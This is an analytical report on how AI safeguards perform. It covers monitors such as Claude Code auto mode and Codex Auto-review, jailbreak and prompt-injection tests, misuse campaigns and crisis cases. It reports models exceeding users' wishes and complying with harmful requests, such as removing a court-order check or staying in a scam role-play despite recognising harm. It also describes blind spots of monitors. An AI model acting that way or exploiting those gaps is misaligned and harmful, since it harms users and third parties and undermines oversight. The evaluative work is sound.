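Another method is to plant known cases and count how many the safeguard catches. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of the permission prompts they see. That rate alone is weak evidence about safety, because most prompts are probably for harmless commands. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89 percent. Testers rejected about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50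 or more prompts, so a human reviewer's catch rate also depends on session length.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. The study also doesn't show how either safeguard handles subtler dangers, since planted cases measure performance only on similar cases. Apollo Research, a British safety company, tested auto mode on harder examples by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen the check, the miss rate across the whole set fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the updated auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. Anthropic says readers should not take 7 percent as the miss rate in real use.

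When two detectors look at the same traffic, an analyst can also estimate how many cases both missed, using the overlap calculation that epidemiologists apply to lists of cases. Anthropic's tester study is a rare chance to check this method, because the true number of dangerous commands is known. Testers and auto mode both blocked 137 commands, auto mode alone blocked 800, and testers alone blocked 6. An analyst who knew only these figures would multiply the two detectors' totals and divide by the overlap (937 × 143 ÷ 137), which gives an estimate of 978 dangerous commands. The analyst would then conclude that about 35 got past both detectors, when the actual number was 110.

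The estimate is too low because the two detectors tend to catch the same cases. Auto mode caught 96 percent of the commands that testers rejected, compared with 88 percent of the ones they approved. This slight overlap was enough to leave two-thirds of the misses out of the estimate. A compiler should therefore treat such an estimate as a minimum unless the detectors rely on quite different evidence. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but never the agent's reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning would complement auto mode better than another monitor that reads commands.

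### Error rates for Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic has published unusually detailed error rates for auto mode. At its launch in March 2026, a single classifier checked potentially risky actions in two stages. The first was a fast filter that gave a yes-or-no verdict on each action, and the second reasoned about the flagged actions before deciding whether to block them. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4 percent. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. In a set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, it raised the share that got through from 6.6 to 17 percent.

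The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee rejected the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which auto mode may be worse at catching. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast filter, which could make the result look better than it should. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

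Other tests of auto mode gave very different miss rates. The table leaves out Apollo's test because Anthropic does not say how many attacks it involved.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Share missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to leak data, March 2026 | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4.4–7.3% |
| Commands planted in the tester study, August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% | 9–13% |
| Real actions that went too far, March 2026 | 52 | 17% | 9–30% |
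| Deliberately ambiguous tasks | 142 | 81% | 74–87% |

The last row comes from an experiment described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, in which things the agent was allowed to touch were placed next to similar things it was not. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the project without a classifier check, so some of the misses involved actions that never reached the classifier. Among those that did, the miss rate was 70 percent. Chance can't explain the difference between 6 and 81 percent, since the intervals are far apart. The tests involved different kinds of danger, and some used different versions of the safeguard, so none of them gives a general miss rate for auto mode.

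A safeguard can block harmless actions, so the number of blocked actions isn't a count of successes. Anthropic says that about 10 percent of sessions at its customer Gusto include a denial, and takes this as evidence that auto mode works. But if auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, as it did in March, about 10 percent of sessions with 26 actions, all harmless, would still include a denial. Gusto's sessions may be shorter, and the classifier has changed since March, so some or most of the denials may be justified. Someone would have to review a sample to find out.

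Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. Of the sessions that its safety pipeline flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose both modes had the same total number of sessions, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions, of which 63 were harmful, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, of which 72 were. The percentages would match Anthropic's, but auto mode would have produced more harmful sessions. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to publish the total number of sessions in each mode and check some that the pipeline didn't flag.

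OpenAI's equivalent for its coding tool Codex is Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes it as a separate agent that approves or denies actions that cross the edge of the sandbox. According to Claw Times, it reviewed 720 such actions in one internal snapshot and rejected seven. Codex then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The rejection rate was about 1 percent, but the failure rate can't be calculated because these figures don't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. In synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3 percent of actions that went too far and 99.3 percent of prompt injection attempts.

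In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare the two systems directly. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. By the rule of three, zero successes in 720 attempts would put a Claude model's failure rate below about 0.4 percent. But if the ten runs of a scenario nearly always end the same way, there are effectively only 72 independent tests, and the limit is about 4 percent.

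The results without either safeguard show how much each one contributed. Attacks on the unprotected OpenAI model succeeded in 19.03 percent of attempts, or about 137 of 720. With Auto-review, 42 succeeded, so it seems to have stopped roughly 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Against Anthropic's unprotected models, the average success rate was only 0.09 percent. If that average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded. Auto mode then had only about two attacks to stop that the models would not have resisted, and a check that missed half of all such attacks would still have a one-in-four chance of stopping both. Claude did better in this comparison mostly because the models resisted the attacks, and the test provides almost no evidence of how well auto mode stops the ones they don't resist. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review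 shortly before Anthropic published the results.

### The insurance index

When nobody has counted demands, analysts can at least compare how fast incidents and use are growing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes this comparison for 2023 to 2025, in an attempt to develop an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Its incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and one series each from OpenAI and Anthropic that combines figures such as banned accounts and content reported to a child protection centre. Its usage index combines the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which counts twice.

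From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose from 1 to 3.77 and the usage index from 1 to 19.26, so incidents per unit of use fell to about 20 percent of their 2023 level. Leaving out any one series changes this to between 11 and 31 percent. Leaving out two at a time produces 36 more versions. The ratio falls in 35 of them and rises sharply in the other, which relies entirely on company figures that are mostly missing for 2023.

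This shows that the fall does not depend on one odd series, but a bias that affects several of them could still produce it. According to the analysis, underreporting in the AI Incident Database has probably grown considerably as failures have become routine. That would lower the ratio even if AI systems failed just as often per use as before. The usage index, which is the denominator, may also overstate how much use has grown, because newer models process far more text to answer the same question and Google's total includes the AI built into its searches. Comparing OpenAI's moderation actions with messages to ChatGPT avoids some of these problems. Between 2024 and 2025, moderation actions grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12 percent. This comparison covers one company and one year, and better detection may have inflated the number of moderation actions.

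The analysis lists other weaknesses. Three annual figures can't establish a trend statistically, the number of lawsuits partly reflects lawyers' interest in AI, and businesses have reasons to keep their failures quiet. The index also doesn't measure how severe the losses are or how often AI systems fail in absolute terms.

The incident index is even less suited to judging safeguards, because it counts banned accounts and removed content as incidents. According to the analysis, including these prevented harms raises the index and so makes the conclusion more cautious. But if Anthropic improved its monitoring and banned twice as many genuine abusers, the index would rise even though the safeguard had improved.

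## How safeguards against deliberate misuse have performed

The public record of deliberate misuse consists mostly of campaigns that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose to describe in their threat reports. The reports rarely give a failure rate, but the best have enough detail for someone classifying the incidents to judge how refusals, filters, account monitoring and bans each performed.

### Four campaigns by layer

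Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed the group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

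Claude's refusal training failed because the operators lied about who they were and why they wanted the work done, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic improved its hacking filters afterwards but doesn't describe what the filters did during the campaign. It detected the group because the activity went on for so long, then spent ten days tracing the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

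Anthropic gives no start date, so outsiders can't calculate the time to detection. But in its examples, Claude needed one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and two to six hours to extract and sort a database. A monitor that needs days of activity to recognise a pattern can limit the number of such thefts but can't prevent the first ones. The bans may not have ended the intrusions, because the group seems to have passed its access to victims' networks to other teams. Claude also hindered the attackers by claiming to have found passwords that didn't work. Nobody designed that as a safeguard, so it gets no outcome code.

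Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic found and banned the accounts, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude.

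In another case, a consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. At his request, Claude removed the check for a court order from the part that compiles dossiers on people. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped him from using Claude to develop the system further. The system runs on local machines with a different model, so the ban did not affect it.

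OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. The model refused to help the user plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. But it edited the user's status reports on similar operations, and OpenAI learned from those reports that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without its model.

The table codes a ban as "held" only if it ended the operation, which is what Anthropic means by "disrupted" in its weapons cases.

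| Campaign | Refusals | Filters | Account monitoring | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Failed | Unknown | Partly worked: the alarm came after some intrusions | Partly worked: other teams may have kept access |
| Yemen rockets | Partly worked, jointly with filters | Partly worked, jointly with refusals | Partly worked: detection came after the test firing | Partly worked: the offline toolkit remains |
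| Mali surveillance | Failed | Unknown | Partly worked: detection came too late to stop the system | Partly worked: only development stopped |
| Campaign against Japan's prime minister | Held on the plan, failed on the status reports | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Google's best-known case can't be coded this way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on investigations of hacked organisations as well as on Gemini, so not all of its cases are evidence about Gemini's safeguards. In this case, Google reports finding a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. It believes the attacker developed the tool with AI and planned to use it widely, and says that finding the tool may have prevented that use. This would be a success for Google's researchers, but it doesn't show how well Gemini's classifiers, built-in protections and account bans perform.

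### What refusals stopped

Refusals worked best against openly malicious requests. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten such requests from an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people in Iran. If there were exactly ten, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the refusal rate is 60 to 98 percent. Claude was less consistent when a request didn't reveal its purpose, and the user still obtained working spyware components.

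In at least six of Anthropic's 2026 cases, Claude refused a request but still did other work that was useful to the user. For example, Claude would not name real people as militants for a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, but it wrote the operation's radio scripts and staff contracts. Claude also refused a request from a Chinese police academic, who tried again and got a document that named ten citizens for the authorities to "control".

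These cases make refusals look less effective than they are, because threat reports cover campaigns and leave out people who asked for something harmful, were refused and gave up. The cases do show that a refusal rarely stops a determined user with a larger project, most of which consists of ordinary programming, translation or editing.

Some safeguards failed even when the harmful purpose wasn't hidden from the model. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run fake dating profiles, and in two weeks of April 2026 it used more than 4,700 of them to talk to at least 25,000 people. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, and Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, sometimes after a user had mentioned a serious illness, but continued anyway.

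A high refusal rate can also hide a complete failure. Some laboratories train their own models on a competitor's answers without permission, a practice known as illicit distillation, and Google (2026) reports frequent attempts against its own products. One laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests to find out which would make it reveal its reasoning. Anthropic says the vast majority failed, but the laboratory then used the ones that worked in a much larger campaign. The safeguard might have blocked 99 percent of the test requests and still failed on nearly every request in that campaign.

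### How long detection took and what bans achieved

Anthropic seldom says when an operation began, but some of its cases show the minimum time that passed before detection. A French-speaking hacker used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers to attack European political parties and related organisations for a month. He had 42 targets and broke into at least 14. An extortion group used one stolen key for about three weeks. Account monitoring has difficulty detecting the misuse of stolen keys because the attacker's activity appears under a legitimate customer's name.

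A network of about 70 fake news sites probably lasted longer. Its sites published nearly identical articles on 11 September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations stopped from December onwards, so the network seems to have run for at least eleven weeks. It published at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic describes the disruption as early on the grounds that hardly any real readers had engaged with the network. The harm was small because few people read the articles, but low readership is little evidence of how quickly the monitoring worked.

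Anthropic caught some operations early. It banned a commercial surveillance firm's account while the firm was still piloting a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and found no evidence that the later stages had been used on real targets. Monitoring and the ban both seem to have worked in this case.

Banned users often come back. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a probably Russian propaganda operation, and reports that more and more of the actors OpenAI bans appear to use several companies' models. A ban by one company may therefore only delay them and cost them some money.

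Restricting who gets access did better in one case. A Russian-speaking criminal who had stolen AI companies' keys tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and according to Anthropic every one failed. This was a success against a real, persistent attack, but it involved only one attacker.

### Filters on weapons content in tests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's main filters against chemical and biological weapons. One classifier reads what the user sends, and another reads the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic built them to stop universal jailbreaks, which get detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. It reasoned that somebody making a weapon needs many correct answers, so an occasional leak matters less than a method that works reliably.

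In a bounty programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a model protected by a prototype filter, for a reward of up to $15,000. None got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, but the filter blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. A revised filter let through 4.4 percent of 10,000 synthetic attacks, while 86 percent succeeded against the unprotected model. The revised filter raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent.

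Anthropic then ran a public challenge for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This is compatible with the bounty result, since by the rule of three, no successes among 183 people could still mean a success rate of up to 1.6 percent per person, and one in 339 is 0.3 percent. The comparison is rough because the filters and the tasks differed. The success rate matters less to an attacker than whether a universal jailbreak exists, because others can copy it once somebody has found it.

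*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computing power and refused 0.05 percent of production traffic. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one high-risk vulnerability. Even such a low refusal rate affects many harmless users. The invented chatbot has 20 million conversations a month, 2,000 of which seek help with a weapon. At a rate of 0.05 percent, the filter would refuse 10,000 conversations. Even if it caught all 2,000 weapon requests, the other 8,000 refusals would be of harmless conversations, four for every harmful one.

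### The same filters in real use

Anthropic has published five cases from 2026 in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could also help someone make a weapon. It believes it is the first company to publish such evidence. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm.

| Research | What happened at the filter |
|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application |
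| Adapting bird flu to mammals | The researcher worked for weeks on older models with weaker safeguards |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Allowed a full grant application, which Claude drafted in about an hour |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Allowed most of the work |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Allowed most of the work |

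Anthropic says the filter is meant to keep information about known weapons with catastrophic potential away from novices. The venom and toxin projects involved new compounds, so the filter let them through by design. The orthopox application was about weakening a virus, though Anthropic accepts that the same knowledge could help strengthen one. These three cases are weak evidence that the filter malfunctions, but they show how much potentially dangerous research it was never meant to stop.

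The chikungunya case is the clearest success. The filter blocked every exchange linked to the requests, and the block led Anthropic to investigate a platform that was giving dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The platform then began using more permissive models for the biology requests that Claude would refuse. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude later helped to edit its results.

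Anthropic also counts the bird flu case in the filter's favour, because the researcher used only its weakest models and got mostly clerical help. The facts also fit a less generous reading, that Anthropic left models with weaker safeguards available and a researcher in a country where it offers no service used them for weeks. Anthropic doesn't report that he tried the newer models, so whether their filter would have stopped him can only be inferred.

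None of the five users was a novice, so these cases can't show how the filter performs against the people it was built to stop. Novices may seldom try to misuse the model, or may give up after the first refusal. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5 with filters that cover a much wider range of biology, and argues that only checks on users' identity and institution can separate legitimate experts from dangerous ones. Such checks would take over part of the filter's job, and their failures would need to be recorded too.

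### How much effort it takes to break a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

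Effort is a useful measure because it gives a buyer some idea of who could get past the safeguards. Ten minutes of work would deter hardly anyone, while seven hours of expert work might stop most people who act on impulse. But the comparison covers two models, one kind of hazard and one team, so it can't establish a trend for the industry or show how well the same models resist fraud or hacking requests. It also doesn't measure how much effort it takes to copy a jailbreak that someone else has found.

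An ordinary attacker might lose the account before the seven hours were up. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Davies and colleagues at the institute describe an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's filters and defeated the input filter on OpenAI's GPT-5. But the attack set off many alerts, so a developer would have a much better chance of stopping it by looking for patterns across requests than by relying on a filter that judges each one alone. These are test results, and they don't show how quickly a developer would respond to those alerts in practice.

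### Whether published bans show success

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. This count includes only detected misuse, so it doesn't show what share of the accounts misusing Claude in this way Anthropic caught. The share would be 92 percent if there were 900 such accounts, and 1 percent if there were 83,000.

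Outside tips reveal a small part of what Anthropic's monitoring missed. Of the nine influence operations in its 2026 report, Anthropic found seven through its own detection or investigations and learned of two through tips, one from a group that investigates Russian influence and the other from OpenAI. The Russian operation was already producing daily radio content when Anthropic learned of it. These figures can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because Anthropic chose which cases to publish and operations that nobody detected aren't counted.

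Anthropic says it can see activity that others can't. A social network usually notices an influence operation once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic may see someone planning the campaign and writing the material. It can then ban the account before the operation finds an audience. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company also looks for leads from partners and public sources, so it doesn't depend entirely on its own detection systems. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, and admits that its safeguards performed unevenly in some of them.

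This is a good argument that bans are useful, and the admissions make the reports more credible than a list of successes would be. But detecting one operation early doesn't help estimate how many others went undetected. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that its Fable and Mythos-class models appear in only one misuse case, which involved illicit distillation. Stronger safeguards may explain this, but the public can't use Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, and misuse of the other models may have gone undetected.

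Developers could better estimate how many misuse groups they miss by checking one another's bans. When OpenAI bans a group, Anthropic could look for that group among its own users and record whether it had already noticed them, and OpenAI could do the same when Anthropic bans one. If both published their results, this would give a miss rate for groups that use more than one company's models, although the true rate would probably be higher, as with other estimates based on overlap.

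## How safeguards for children and people in crisis have performed

Safeguards for children and people in crisis include crisis responses, age limits, parental controls, filters on sexual images, and referral to human reviewers or the police. While someone who uses a chatbot to build spyware is usually trying to get past its safeguards, these mostly apply to ordinary use, as when a teenager writes that he wants to die. There is less evidence about them than about hackers, because the conversations are private and the person harmed is sometimes a child who never used the system.

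### What went wrong in 1,331 incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a minor or could have done so. They took 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from the public repository AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. The collection covers any kind of AI, including chatbots and a robotaxi that failed to stop for a school bus.

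After a pilot round, two team members independently coded each remaining incident for the harm to the child, the wider harm to society and one main type of failure. They settled disagreements by discussion.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Share | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people deployed or governed the system | 779 | 59% | Violation of contextual norms (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
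| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | General unreliability (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Privacy leaks (nearly all) |

A system violates contextual norms when its behavior is unsuitable for its setting, such as the age of its users. Jiao and colleagues conclude that tests of the model alone cannot anticipate most of the harm children suffer, and that content filters are not enough.

The counts are weaker evidence about filters than that conclusion suggests. In 2023 Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The study classes this as a contextual violation, but a filter that took the registered age into account might have stopped it. The same problem affects the 447 incidents of sexualisation or sexual exploitation. The coders attributed 138 to contextual violations, 100 to malicious use and 78 to breaches of rules or poor governance.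 The study infers from this that controls on misuse would miss most of the incidents, but a filter that blocks requests to undress a child in a photograph does so whatever the user's motive. The failure types describe what was wrong with a situation, so anyone compiling a record would still have to work out which safeguard should have acted.

An earlier study, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), shows how little such collections reveal about safeguards. Li and colleagues coded 499 incidents, allowing several failures for each, and recorded a failure of safety guardrails in only 13, or 2.6 percent. Guardrails did not necessarily hold in the other 486. Li and colleagues coded 198 incidents as malicious use, and many of these involved deepfakes that a tool had produced just as its user wanted. In those cases a guardrail either missed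 the request or did not exist.

Jiao and colleagues call their findings on failure types provisional. On a random sample of 150 incidents, coders' agreement beyond chance on failure types was 0.67, below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions. The coders had particular trouble distinguishing contextual violations from breaches of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair falls within a single row of the table, so the row totals are probably more reliable than the counts for each type.

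The study's source databases are also biased towards English-language reports and sudden, visible harms, and related events may appear more than once. Every account comes from an adult third party such as a journalist or a litigant. The coders did not record which company made or ran the system, so the data can't be used to compare developers.

The image cases also show why some safeguards could not have worked. In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images, which spread through messaging groups. Age limits or parental controls on the girls' accounts could not have protected them, because they never used the app. Jiao and colleagues describe the tool as having no restriction on depicting identifiable minors, so the image filter is coded "absent". An age check on the students who made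 the images might have helped, but it is not known whether the app had one.

### Replaying real conversations through filters

A compiler who can't find out what a filter did in an incident can still test what other filters would have done. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and found 68 harmful chatbot conversations with enough recorded text to replay. They made a safe version of each by having a language model rewrite the chatbot's replies and then editing the result by hand, for a total of 136 examples. They ran these through ten moderation systems and, for comparison, three general-purpose language models instructed to act as moderators.

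| System | Harmful conversations flagged (of 68) | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
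| LangChain evaluator | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| *Gemini 1.5 Pro as moderator* | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |
| *Claude 3.7 Sonnet as moderator* | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| *GPT-4o as moderator* | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

The percentages in the last column differ from the published false positive rates, which are false alarms as a share of all alarms, not of all safe conversations. LLM Guard's published rate is 40 percent, although it flagged 35 of the 68 safe conversations (51 percent).

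Much of the gap between the moderation systems and the general-purpose models comes from what each was designed or told to detect, and how much of the conversation it received. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which a filter for hate or self-harm isn't designed to catch. The three general-purpose models were given RealHarm's own list of ten hazards and the whole conversation, whereas most of the moderation systems received one message or one turn at a time. Le Jeune and colleagues warn that 68 conversations are too few for a quantitative benchmark. One of the ten hazards is bad guidance to vulnerable people, but the rates in the table combine all ten, so they don't show how well any filter detects a crisis.

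The scoring also favoured some filters. If a filter could not follow a conversation, the testers counted a harmful conversation as detected when the filter flagged any message, including the user's. In the safe versions, they checked only the chatbot's replies. In one example, a user asked Microsoft's chatbot Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay replied that it was made up. A filter that flagged every mention of the Holocaust would have received credit for catching Tay's answer, and flagging the same question in the safe version would not have counted as a false alarm.

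Replay can show whether a particular filter, with particular settings, recognises a conversation known to have gone wrong, but not how often a deployed product fails. The 68 conversations all got past whatever safeguards the product had, and any conversations those safeguards stopped never became incidents. If a chatbot already used one of the ten filters, its incidents would be mostly conversations that the filter had missed, so the filter would do badly on replay even if it had stopped thousands of others. Replay also leaves out account bans and human reviewers, and it can't show whether a blocked user would have given up, rephrased the question or gone to another chatbot.

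### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

The best-documented crisis case is a lawsuit in which the two sides dispute much of what happened. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts the previous December and that it answered his questions about methods. They say it sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

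OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its court reply, it says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argues that he broke the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer called the reply "disturbing", PC Gamer reports. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check either account against them.

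The table combines these claims with the safeguards listed in *Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2025.

| Layer | What the sources show or allege | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Training not to give self-harm instructions | The parents allege that it gave them, and OpenAI's claim that he worked around the filters implies that some answers got through | Failed |
| Referral to crisis lines | More than 100 times by OpenAI's count, but often missing by the parents' account | Partly worked |
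| Classifier that flags messages | Allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm | Held on those messages; misses unknown |
| Automatic blocking of replies | No account of what it did in this case | Unknown |
| Age check | The parents want the court to make one mandatory | Unknown |
| Parental controls | OpenAI introduced them in September 2025, after his death | Absent |
| Referral to the police | OpenAI's stated policy excluded self-harm | Absent |

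Confidence in these codes is low, and a trial could change them. The parents also allege that, in the months before his death, OpenAI relaxed safeguards that would have kept ChatGPT out of conversations about self-harm (Ostrovsky, TIME, 2025). If they prove this, those safeguards would need their own line with the code "switched off".

The two accounts of the crisis referrals can both be true. According to Tech Policy Press, the complaint counts 213 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT. In such a long exchange, ChatGPT could have referred him to help 100 times and still failed to do so on many other occasions. OpenAI has published a count of successful referrals but not of the times one was needed, and neither side has published a count of the failures. Whether ChatGPT caused his death is a separate question from whether its safeguards worked. Even if a court accepted OpenAI's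 argument about the cause, the refusals would still be coded "failed".

The complaint's figures on the classifier suggest that detection was not the main weakness. Of the 377 flagged messages, the system allegedly rated 181 as self-harm with more than 50 percent confidence, and 23 with more than 90 percent. It would be more useful to know what each flag triggered, but the public accounts don't establish this.

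In an August 2025 statement that did not name Raine, OpenAI acknowledged a weakness that matters in cases like his. It said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when somebody first mentions suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later. OpenAI also said that its classifiers had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they rated it as less severe than it was.

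Long conversations would be risky even if the training did not degrade. If each reply to a mention of suicide had a 1 percent chance of being harmful, whatever came before, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 213 would be 1 − 0.99²¹³, or about 88 percent. A safeguard that works 99 percent of the time can therefore fail most people who mention suicide that often.

### OpenAI's figures on crisis conversations

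OpenAI has published more about such conversations than most of what a lawsuit reveals. The 0.15 percent figure that Mengesha and colleagues used to estimate harm across all chatbots comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), dated 27 October. The company also gives shares of messages and figures for two other kinds of conversation:

| Sign in the conversation | Users in a given week | Messages |
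|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent (messages also include suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October share still applied, about 1.35 million of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. OpenAI cautions that its estimates could change substantially, because such conversations are rare and hard to detect.

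The company also reported testing an updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Automated graders judged 91 percent of its responses compliant with the intended behavior, up from 77 percent for the version released in August. The next table converts these scores to failure rates and compares the drop with OpenAI's estimate of the drop in failures during real use.

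| Subject | Test failures, August version | Test failures, October version | Fall in tests | Estimated fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The test predicted the improvement in real use quite well for suicide and self-harm, but overstated it for the other two subjects. OpenAI says error rates on these difficult conversations do not represent average traffic, so multiplying the 9 percent by 1.35 million would not show how many people received a bad response.

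The estimates from real use come closer to recording how the safeguards performed, but OpenAI gives only the relative change. A 65 percent fall could take the failure rate from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. The estimates also depend on how well the company finds the relevant conversations. If it misses people who hint at suicide indirectly, the estimates leave out any bad responses those people receive.

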